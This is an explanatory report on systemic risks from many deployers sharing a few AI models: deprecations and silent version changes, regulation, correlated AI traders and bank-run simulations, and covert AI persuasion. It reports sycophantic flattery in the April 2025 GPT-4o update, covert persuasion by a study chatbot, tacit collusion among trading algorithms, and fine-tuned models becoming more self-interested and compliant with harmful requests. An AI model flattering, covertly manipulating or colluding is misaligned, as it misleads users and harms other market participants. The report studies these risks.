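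Anthropic now gives customers less notice before it retires a model. In about autumn 2024, its *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice and a year of guaranteed availability from launch. Now a customer may have two months to choose a replacement, test it and switch. Anthropic also tells users that it has deprecated most of its models about a year after release. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped working exactly one year after the date in its full name, 5 August 2025.

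A model's retirement date can also depend on how a customer gets the model. OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT users about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Business customers could keep it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and developers can use it through the API until January 2027. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells Claude, sets its own retirement dates. Dependent products therefore don't always change on the same day, but everyone who buys a model the same way gets the same deadline.

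Retiring models can also make products more alike. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both on 14 January 2027, and it recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four. If the businesses using these models all followed this advice, they would end up on the same model, and their remaining errors would probably become more correlated.

Businesses that have fine-tuned a model lose more. OpenAI retires a fine-tuned version together with its base model, so a law firm that trained GPT-4o on its own documents would lose that version on 14 January too. It could not then repeat the training on a newer model through OpenAI's self-serve platform, because OpenAI stops accepting new training jobs there on 6 January.

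### When the test report describes another model

Suppose a vendor built its hiring tool on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released on 13 August 2026, and spent September testing the tool for accuracy and discrimination. From 8 October, Gemini 3.8 Flash handled the tool's requests, although the vendor had not changed its code, which still requested Gemini 3.7 Flash. The vendor's test report now named a model that no longer produced the tool's rankings.

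Gemini 3.8 Flash had been on sale since 2 September, so a careful vendor had five weeks to compare the two models, but it had to know that the comparison was urgent. On 18 September Google wrote that its 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice, and on 2 November it announced their replacement.

A supermarket chain that bought the tool would be in a weaker position than the vendor, because it might not know which model the tool uses, let alone when the model changes. Other vendors that had pinned Gemini 3.7 Flash would find their test results outdated on the same day, and if a regulator had reviewed each of their products in September, its reports would all describe a model that nobody could use any more.

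This matters only if a new version behaves differently in ways that affect the product. Providers release new versions because they are better on average across many tasks, but a vendor can infer little from that average about one task, such as ranking CVs for warehouse jobs.

### Evidence that behaviour changes between versions

The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions, and both models made more formatting mistakes in code.

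Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study mistook a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. Its first version tested only prime numbers, so a model would have scored 100% by calling every number prime and zero by calling every number composite. They also noted that the study counted code as faulty if the model put formatting marks around it, without checking whether the code itself worked.

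The 84% and 51% come from a later edition, which used equal numbers of primes and composites. Always giving the same answer would score 50% on that test, which is about what the model scored in June but far below its March score. The objection about code is still a valid criticism of what the study measured. But a few unexpected characters can break a product that passes a model's output straight to another program, regardless of the model's ability.

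The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and then withdrew in April 2025 is the clearest case of one change affecting a very large number of people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update in ChatGPT on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

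Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Developers who used an older pinned version through the API had not received the update, so their products would have stayed the same.

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The combined model generally did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not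 announce it in advance.

Changes to a model can also improve its behaviour. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis et al., 2026) repeated a test of harmful and helpful behaviour in long chatbot conversations. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In early October, under the same API name, it showed about ten times as much positive behaviour as negative. The test's original developers produced the August results, so differences in how the two teams ran it could explain part of the gap. But GPT-4o's results were about the same both times, which makes that explanation less likely. A business that rejected GPT-5 in August because of this test would have been relying on an outdated result by October.

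Kaplan (2026) writes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that none of these studies established how small a change it could detect. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and a second model that grades the answers also makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring this noise by asking one version the same questions again. Its answers differed in 2.8% of cases in one comparison and 7.0% in another.

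Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from the same model, so any difference between them had to be noise. He then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful, and asked them about other subjects. Training on harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. An average over all the questions would have hidden this, because only some kinds of behaviour changed.

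One of the two models can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning switched on, it answered much like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. Its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew when reasoning was switched off. A deployer that tests a model with reasoning on and later reduces it to save money may therefore expose a flaw that the original tests could not have found. The models were much smaller than those on sale, and Kaplan changed them deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause hidden shifts like this.

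### Nineteen days without two models

A provider can also lose the right to offer a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and disabled both models for all customers that evening, because it saw no other way to comply.

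Requests for either model returned an error, and businesses had no notice period in which to test a substitute. Anthropic's other models kept working, so the quickest fix was to change the model name in the software, for instance to Claude Opus 4.8, and accept weaker results on the hardest tasks. A business that had already tested a second model could do this in minutes, but one whose instructions and safety checks suited only Fable 5 had to choose between an untested substitute and no service. Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

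The damage would probably have been worse a year later. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, so customers had only three days to build on it, and many would still have had their settings for the previous model. Businesses that have relied on one model for a year may have no recent setup to go back to, and they might all turn to the same substitute at once. Anthropic says it retires old models to make room for new ones, which suggests that it does not keep much computing power idle for such a rush.

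A fallback model from another company would protect against an order addressed to one provider, but it costs money to maintain because the deployer has to test both models and repeat the tests whenever either changes. In response to the order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on their users' nationality.

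### When a changed model counts as new in law

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess it again after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If another person or company makes the modification, they take on the provider's duties.

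Replacing the foundation model beneath a hiring tool could easily meet this test. Recital 128 cites a change of operating system or software architecture as one that may affect compliance, and a change of model seems at least as important. But the vendor has to test the new model to know whether it affects compliance, and it has no reason to test if it never learns of the switch. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation for such vendors up to date, but it sets no minimum notice period for replacing or retiring a model.

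Short model lifetimes also affect the exemption for high-risk systems that go on sale before December 2027, because a system loses the exemption if its design changes significantly. If replacing the model counts as such a change, most exempt tools that depend on rented models will lose the exemption fairly soon. If it doesn't, a tool could run on an entirely different model by 2030 and still be exempt.

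Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model legally remains the same model whatever its original provider does to it after the main training run. An update like the one to GPT-4o would therefore not create a new model, however much it changed the model's behaviour. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴ operations.

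Computing power is easy to check in advance, but it is a poor predictor of behaviour. The fine-tuning in Kaplan's experiment used far less than a third of the original computing power and still made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. An outside study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in October 2025 proposes classifying modified models as new based on changes in their behaviour. The study is part of a collection that informed the guidelines, but the guidelines use computing power instead. A behavioural rule would fit the risk better, but authorities would have to decide which behaviours to test and how much change makes a model new. A company also could not be sure of its legal position until it had trained the model.

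The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can instead approve some changes to medical devices before they happen. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

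For example, a plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that the new version misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of test images. Otherwise, the old version stays in use. Similarly, under the AI Act, when a high-risk system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

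Advance approval works best when the manufacturer decides when a new version goes live. A manufacturer that relies on a "latest" name can't promise to test each version before it goes live. A manufacturer that pins its model can, but only if its tests fit within the provider's notice period. A plan that needs six months of clinical data would not work if the provider gives 60 days' notice.

### One fix for everyone, or one new fault

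Shared updates spread repairs as well as faults. In the example of the forty clinics, suppose the provider discovers that the model confuses two drug names and corrects the error. Clinics whose software uses the newest release get the correction immediately, without having to find the error themselves. Clinics whose software is pinned to an older version keep the fault until their vendors switch. Pinning protects a product from new mistakes but preserves the known ones, which is most dangerous when a known mistake is a security flaw that attackers can look up.

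To help decide when to switch, a deployer can run a regression test, which puts the same cases through the old and new versions and compares the results. OpenAI recommends this comparison before every move to a replacement model. The deployer has to run the test while the old model is still available.

However, small tests can easily miss an increase in errors. Suppose an update doubles the share of a clinic's notes that contain an error, from 2% to 4%, and the clinic checks 200 notes from each version. On average, it will find four errors in the old notes and eight in the new ones. If the notes are independent, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96)/200], or 1.7 percentage points, almost as large as the difference. The clinic would have only about a 20% chance of getting a statistically significant result, and would need around 1,140 notes from each version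 to raise that chance to 80%. Running the same notes through both versions can considerably reduce the number needed.

If the forty clinics combined their results, they would have 8,000 notes from each version and would almost certainly detect the change. The provider serves all the clinics, so it is better placed than any one of them to collect the results, but it may need their help to tell a wrong drug name from a right one.

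A provider can also release an update in stages, starting with a small share of users and stopping if something goes wrong. If a model has 500 million weekly users, a first stage of 1% would expose 5 million of them to a fault. But rare harms are hard to detect in a small group. A harm that affects one in a million users each week would produce about five cases a week in the first stage, compared with about 500 in a full release.

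OpenAI first tried the GPT-4o update on a small group, and those users' reactions helped persuade it to proceed. A longer trial might have produced the same approval, because users gave higher ratings to the agreeable answers that were the problem. Since then OpenAI has committed to testing for sycophancy before each release, blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and announcing even subtle updates. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

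## Trading and lending systems that react alike

In a financial market, one firm's error can make other firms' errors worse, because each firm that sells lowers the price for all the others. This doesn't happen when an update makes the software in forty clinics confuse two drug names.

### How selling leads to more selling

Suppose ten funds each hold $100 million of the same bond, financed with $80 million of borrowed money and $20 million of their own. Their lenders require that a fund's bonds be worth no more than five times its own money. If the price falls by 2%, each fund's bonds are worth $98 million and its own money shrinks to $18 million. Five times $18 million is $90 million, so each fund has to sell $8 million of bonds to repay debt.

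Selling is a sensible precaution for one fund, but the sale lowers the price further, which forces another sale. The table shows the total fall in price, including the first 2%.

| Effect of sales on the price | One fund has to sell | All ten funds have to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 1% for every $80 million sold | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| Falls 2% for every $80 million sold | 2.2% | 9.8% |

A risk manager who considered only one fund's sales would expect them to add 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points to the fall. If all ten funds sell in the less liquid market, the total fall is almost five times the original shock, even if the bond's issuer is as financially sound as before.

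Cecchetti and colleagues call this kind of shared holding a common exposure, one of five sources of systemic risk in their report for the ESRB. Another is leverage, the use of borrowed money, which forced the funds to sell. The remaining sources are promises to pay out at short notice that are backed by assets that are hard to sell, links between institutions, and services that have few substitutes. They check each source against eleven existing features of AI. Model uniformity, the widespread use of similar models, can worsen four of the five, and only the difficulty of monitoring AI can worsen all of them. They identify possible routes to a crisis but don't estimate how likely or severe any of them is.

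Similar models might recommend the same bond to all ten funds, and later recommend selling it in response to the same news. If the sales happened quickly, there would be less time to stop them. Cecchetti and colleagues also point out that people abandon algorithms quickly once they notice errors. If investors discovered a flaw in a model that many of them used, they might all reverse its recommended trades at about the same time.

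However, finance was already fairly uniform before language models. The report notes that the four largest suppliers of financial risk-management systems have more than half the market, and that risk managers learned the same theory from the same textbooks. It also acknowledges that some researchers expect AI to make markets more efficient because it processes information better than people do. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI traders would behave more alike than the people and programs they replace.

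### Do more capable models trade more alike?

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers gave seven language models 64 market scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They ran each scenario five times with each model and averaged that model's trades.

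A good trader buys when the price is below the true value and sells when it is above. Ross and colleagues estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between price and true value, then subtracted that response from its trades. The remainder reflected everything else, such as a tendency to follow trends. They then measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

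The more capable the two models were, the more closely their remainders matched. The researchers measured capability with general tests unrelated to trading. Depending on the test, capability and whether the models came from the same company together explained 48% or 58% of the differences between pairs, though coming from the same company made no significant difference by itself. By the variance formula, combining any number of such models would leave about half of a single model's variance.

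The claim that buying from different companies misses the main cause of correlation is tentative. Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models shared more of their mistakes, but in their much larger sample, models from the same company agreed more than models from different companies. Ross and colleagues had little data for this comparison. Their appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so among any seven of them, only three of the 21 pairs are from the same company. The pairs are also not independent, since each model appears in six of them.

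The link with capability may also have a less worrying explanation, which is noise. If weaker models answer more erratically, averaging five responses would leave more noise in their trades, and noise lowers the measured correlation between two models even when they have the same underlying tendencies. The remainders are also not necessarily errors, since two good traders might both be right to give weight to an analyst's warning.

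### Sound and misleading information

Ross and colleagues next simulated markets in a single asset, each lasting 100 rounds. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 two-thirds of the way through. In each market, copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The price rose when traders bought more than they sold, and fell when they sold more.

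The larger the share of AI traders, the more closely the price followed the true value. With only AI traders, the average gap between the two was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but also the most cautious, so it corrected wrong prices more slowly. Acting alike helped here because all the traders pushed the price in the right direction.

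The result reversed when the traders shared bad information. In every round, each trader received eight comments saying that its estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high and that it should use a lower figure. Suppose a trader correctly estimates the value at 120 when the price is 100. It buys if it ignores the comments, but if it accepts that its estimate is 25% too high, it lowers the estimate to 96 and sells, which moves the price further from the true value.

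Each increase in the share of AI traders now made the price less accurate. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times as large as in markets with only noise traders. 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. When the comments were neutral, the figure was 100% for all three.

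The test was severe because the comments were unanimous, never stopped and included an instruction, so it measured whether the models followed bad advice as well as whether they herded. The simulation also had no well-informed trader who could profit by betting against the models, as a hedge fund might in a real market. The researchers ran each version of the market only five times with sound information and three times with added comments. They used models far weaker than the best now available and did not mix different models in one market. Three models are too few to show that markets become less stable as traders become more capable, although the paper's title suggests it.

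Evidence from forecasting supports the narrower finding that language models' judgements overlap. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) cites a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. That implies an average correlation of about 0.68 between their errors, not far from the 0.77 Spiro measured.

### Runs on funds and banks

A financial institution can also fail because its investors all want their money back at once. In *AI and Financial Stability*, Danielsson (2025) writes that each bank must choose at the start of a crisis whether to run or stay. If the shock is mild, the bank does best to stay and absorb it, and may profit by buying what others sell. If others are about to run, it may need to get out before them.

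*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice with a simulated mutual fund, in which AI investors decide whether to redeem their shares for cash or keep them. It compares language models with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. A Q-learning algorithm keeps a score for each action, adjusts the score after every payoff and usually takes the action with the highest score.

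When there was some risk that the fund would default, all the Q-learning investors redeemed, even if the economy was strong and they had no reason to. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. Suppose redeeming always pays 5, while staying pays 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 9. If the algorithm moves its estimate halfway towards each new payoff, one default cuts its estimate for staying from 9 to 4.5, and it switches to redeeming. It then rarely receives the payoffs of 10 that would correct the estimate.

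The language models never redeemed when the economy was strong. In middling conditions, an investor should do whatever the others will do, so economic theory allows two outcomes, one where investors stay and one where they redeem. The models were unpredictable in these conditions, and copies of one model with identical instructions made different guesses about what the others would do.

When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, the copies' guesses became more similar and they took the same action. This makes the outcome easier to predict but does not rule out a run, because the shared action may be to redeem. The Q-learning investors did not respond to this information.

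Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) found in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* that language models were much more prone to bank runs. In each simulation, 15 depositors decided in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw from a bank that would survive if they stayed. They could see the bank's finances from the previous round but couldn't communicate. The researchers ran five simulations with each of seven models, using the same model for all 15 depositors. The bank failed in 77% of the simulations.

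The two studies' results are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Fu and colleagues deliberately set the bank's finances near the point where it could either survive or fail, which resembles the intermediate conditions in which Anand and colleagues found language models unpredictable. But when Fu and colleagues made conditions easier, still only 3 of 20 banks survived.

The method could also exaggerate withdrawals. Each model reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used that probability to draw its action at random. A depositor that reported only 5% in every round would have a 46% chance of withdrawing at least once in 12 rounds. But this cannot explain most of the failures, because the average reported probability rose towards 53%.

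The differences between models were large and did not carry over from one task to another. The bank survived all five runs with a DeepSeek model and failed in all five with Claude Sonnet. In a second simulation, in which lenders chose whether to renew a company's loans, the company survived three of five runs with Sonnet and none with DeepSeek. A regulator that certified a model as stable based on one of these tests could be badly wrong about its stability in the other.

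Fu and colleagues also let depositors form coalitions whose members promised not to withdraw without notice. The failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. Commitments worked best when many depositors made them early, before withdrawals had weakened the bank. Paying depositors to stay helped less, partly because the bank had to count the promised payments as debts.

### Lenders that pull back together

The loan simulation shows how cautious lenders can force a borrower into default when it could have repaid them. The simulation had eight lenders and one company, whose assets paid out later than its debts fell due. If the lenders demanded repayment early, the company had to sell assets at a discount. The company defaulted in 29 of 35 runs, and 26 of those defaults came before any of its assets had paid out.

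A shared credit model could cause the same problem among lenders that never consider what the others will do. Suppose a financially sound manufacturer has to refinance a loan every year. If one lender's model lowers its ratings for the whole industry after a bad quarter, the company can borrow elsewhere, but if ten lenders use the same model, all ten turn the company down and it defaults. The default then enters the lenders' records and appears to confirm that the model was right, so similar companies may find it harder to borrow next time.

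Nobody knows how modern AI lending systems would behave in a recession. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund told central bankers in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) that models which work well in normal times may behave differently when defaults rise and credit becomes scarce. The records they learn from may also include few severe downturns. Adrian said banks mostly describe generative AI as helping loan officers process information faster. The officers could in principle correct a shared error, but only if they had reason to doubt the model and time to check its work.

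### Traders that learn not to compete

AI traders can also profit at other people's expense by acting alike. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators that had private information about an asset and learned to trade through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The speculators earned more than they would have in a competitive market, without any agreement, communication or intent to collude.

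An informed trader who buys heavily pushes up the price and reveals that the asset is worth more, which reduces the profit on further purchases. If all the informed traders hold back, they can profit from what they know for longer. One way the algorithms sustained this restraint was with "price-trigger" strategies, in which a suspicious price movement sets off a period of more aggressive trading. The threat discourages any one trader from buying too much. When informed traders hold back, prices reflect less of what they know, so other investors have a poorer guide to what the asset is worth.

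In this market the learning algorithms raised one another's profits, while in the simulated mutual fund they all lost by redeeming. An algorithm's success in one market therefore does not show that many copies of it would be safe in another. Sophia Kazinnik, a researcher on the mutual fund study, called the choice of AI type "a new form of model risk" in an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025).

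### How much financial firms let AI decide

How much trading involves AI depends on what counts as AI. Algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading volume in the United States and other large markets, according to figures that Anand and colleagues cite. In most of this trading, language models do not choose the investments. Adrian describes the use of models in liquid markets as well established and expects generative AI to speed up the writing and testing of trading strategies.

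Firms rarely give the newer systems the final decision. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, but most uses in finance involve limited autonomy, according to *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026), which summarises an October speech by Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB). In a 2026 survey, 5% of asset managers had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

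These figures are much higher than older surveys suggest. In spring 2023, most of the 85 EU banks in a survey cited by Cecchetti and colleagues neither used AI for the tasks the survey listed nor planned to do so soon. Very few used language models. In insurance, half the firms in a 2024 survey used AI for non-life business, and 24% used it for life insurance. The surveys define AI differently, so the figures are only a rough guide to how quickly its use has grown.

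Investors who make their own decisions can still act alike if they rely on the same AI system. If a thousand investors ask the same chatbot whether to sell and follow its advice, the effect on the price is much the same as if the chatbot had traded for them. Fu and colleagues note that an AI assistant from the Chinese company Ant Group recommends investment products to tens of millions of people. A survey of autonomous trading would not count these users, although a fault in the assistant's advice could lead many of them to make the same mistake.

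The ECB's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026) warns that institutions may share a risk even if they use the same technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, a fault at an AI provider could disrupt both a bank that uses its model to detect fraud and one that uses it to score borrowers.

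Banks can also share an exposure to AI without using it, by lending to companies whose business AI is changing. About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year. If a new model suddenly made one kind of company less profitable, all the banks that had lent heavily to such companies would face losses at the same time.

### Has a real market event been traced to shared AI models?

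There appears to be no confirmed case of a crash or bank run caused by firms relying on the same foundation model. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, calls simultaneous selling by similar models a "mechanistically plausible" risk. The evidence for the mechanism comes mainly from simulations.

The nearest precedent is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which happened long before firms could trade with language models. Ross and colleagues attribute the crash, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, to trading algorithms with similar rules of thumb. Cecchetti and colleagues think flash crashes have had a limited effect on the financial system so far, because prices quickly recovered and few institutions suffered, but they worry that AI could speed up reactions in other parts of the system. Adrian adds that less liquid markets may lack the circuit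 breakers (automatic pauses in trading) that have helped to contain stress on exchanges.

Depositors can also react alike without AI. Fu and colleagues recount that customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day in March 2023. So if AI investors all sold at once, an investigator would still have to work out whether a shared model had caused it or whether people reading the same news would have done the same.

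A fall in the share prices of AI companies is a separate risk from automated systems reacting alike, because many investors hold the same shares and could lose money together even if people made every decision to buy and sell. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that these prices depend on very ambitious expectations of profit.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that shared models are safe, because authorities have little information about who uses which model. The ECB's research calls for better data on AI use. If ten funds sold the same bond within a minute, their trading records would show the sales but not necessarily whether the same model had recommended them.

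## Small influences and delegated decisions across a whole economy

When a thousand investors follow the same chatbot's advice to sell, the price falls quickly and the fall is visible in trading records. People also ask chatbots about politics, money and work, and they let AI prepare or make decisions they used to make themselves. If these habits change a society, the change may take years, and no single conversation or decision will look harmful.

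### How a slight slant could add up

A widely used assistant influences which facts its users see and how those facts are framed. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that this can gradually change what people know and believe. A change too slight to matter much in one user could affect society if it occurred in millions.

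Röttger and colleagues' examples include an assistant that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it, a model that falls back on gender stereotypes when it writes stories, one that treats American customs as normal everywhere, and one that gives misleading answers about climate change. None of these requires an advanced model or misuse. Röttger and colleagues expect less severe harm from them than from dangerous capabilities, because wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they think these risks are "almost certainly materialising right now", since so many people already use the models.

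Slanted models exist and have millions of users. The argument also requires that a slight slant changes people's minds, which is harder to show.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

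Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The covert effect may have been even smaller than estimated, or much larger. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, more than twice the estimated effect. Adjusting for people's original views would narrow the margin, but probably not enough to tell a tiny effect from none. Even at the top of the unadjusted range, covert argument would have had about a third of the effect of the open conversation.

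The gap may partly reflect how much argument people received. A covert chatbot has to wait for the topic to come up and then can't say much without giving itself away, while an open persuader can raise the topic and argue at length. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers mainly because it produced more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. So the covert effect may be small partly because some people hardly encountered the chatbot's arguments, not necessarily because they resisted them.

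Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no real-world sign of the strong effects that researchers measure in studies.

### One percentage point in a large population

Suppose 40 million people vote in a referendum, and half of them use the same assistant, which leans slightly against the proposal. If the users are evenly split, 10 million of them start out in favour. If the assistant persuaded 1% of those to vote against, support would fall by 100,000 votes, or 0.25 percentage points. That would defeat a proposal that would otherwise have passed by 50.1% to 49.9%, but not one that would have passed by 51% to 49%.

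The experiment's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions and would have shifted a referendum by less than this. An assistant with a consistent slant would push everyone the same way, and could do so on hundreds of topics at once.

The long-term effect depends on how fast it fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36–42% of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month among people in the UK. If covert influence faded at that rate, and each eight weeks added another point, the total would level off at about 1.2 points. If none of it faded, the total after a year would be 6.5 points. If it faded quickly at first and slowly afterwards, the total would be in between.

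Competition between assistants could also limit the effect, because opposite slants partly cancel out. But models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so they may share slants too. In that case, switching to a rival assistant would not help much.

An effect of 1 point is small for an experiment but not for politics. Campaigns pay for advertisements even though research cited in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that campaign advertisements moved people's choice of candidate by 0.7 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

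### Slants that nobody intended

Velez and colleagues instructed their chatbot to argue, but Röttger and colleagues are more concerned about models that favor one side without being instructed to. The evidence on whether models do this is conflicting.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compared models instructed to argue for a side with models that only discussed the issue. The instructed models were clearly persuasive. Ordinary informational conversation had no detectable effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, even a model with no instruction to persuade shifted opinions compared with a control group. The studies differ in topic and medium, so it is unclear which result would hold for everyday use.

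People may also be less guarded with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

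In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An unintended slant doesn't fit neatly into either category. If an assistant regularly leaves out one side's best argument, its users have no reasoning to inspect, but nobody has set out to deceive them.

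### Advice that is sensible for one household

An AI assistant can change what people do without changing what they believe. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned some of them to discuss inflation and their finances with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back.

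The advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending. It did little to change how uncertain they were, how they explained inflation or how well they understood economics. A survey of opinions alone would therefore have missed most of the effect.

Cutting back is reasonable advice for a family worried about rising prices, but one family's spending is another's income. Suppose a third of households ask an AI assistant and each cuts its spending by 3% on its advice. Total consumer spending would fall by 1%. Since consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, output would fall by roughly 0.7%, before counting the effects of the resulting job losses. This would deepen a recession, but it could help slow inflation if prices were rising because people were spending too much.

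Writing and ideas could become more alike for similar reasons. Röttger and colleagues warn that a model with American habits could gradually make other cultures more uniform and serve their members less well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI suggests phrasings and affects aesthetic choices even when a person is nominally the author. AI-written text then enters later models' training data.

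One example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and later models learned from this text. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. This shows a pattern spreading between models through public text, but it is much weaker evidence that people's own writing or ideas have converged.

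### Why institutions need people

A shift in opinion can be estimated mostly by multiplication, but some harms are harder to add up. Hacker and colleagues distinguish the sum of individual harms from collective harms, in which a social institution stops performing its function. Delegating decisions to AI could cause collective harm even if every delegated decision were good.

Kulveit and colleagues make the most detailed argument for this. They think people could permanently lose control over the economy, culture and the state without any AI trying to seize power. Their argument begins with why these systems serve people at all.

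People control institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Institutions also depend on people in ways nobody designed as a form of control. About 60% of US output pays for labour, and workers spend most of what they earn. A customer can buy coffee because growers, shippers and baristas want to be paid, and the customer has money because someone pays for the customer's own work. If companies no longer needed workers, most people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

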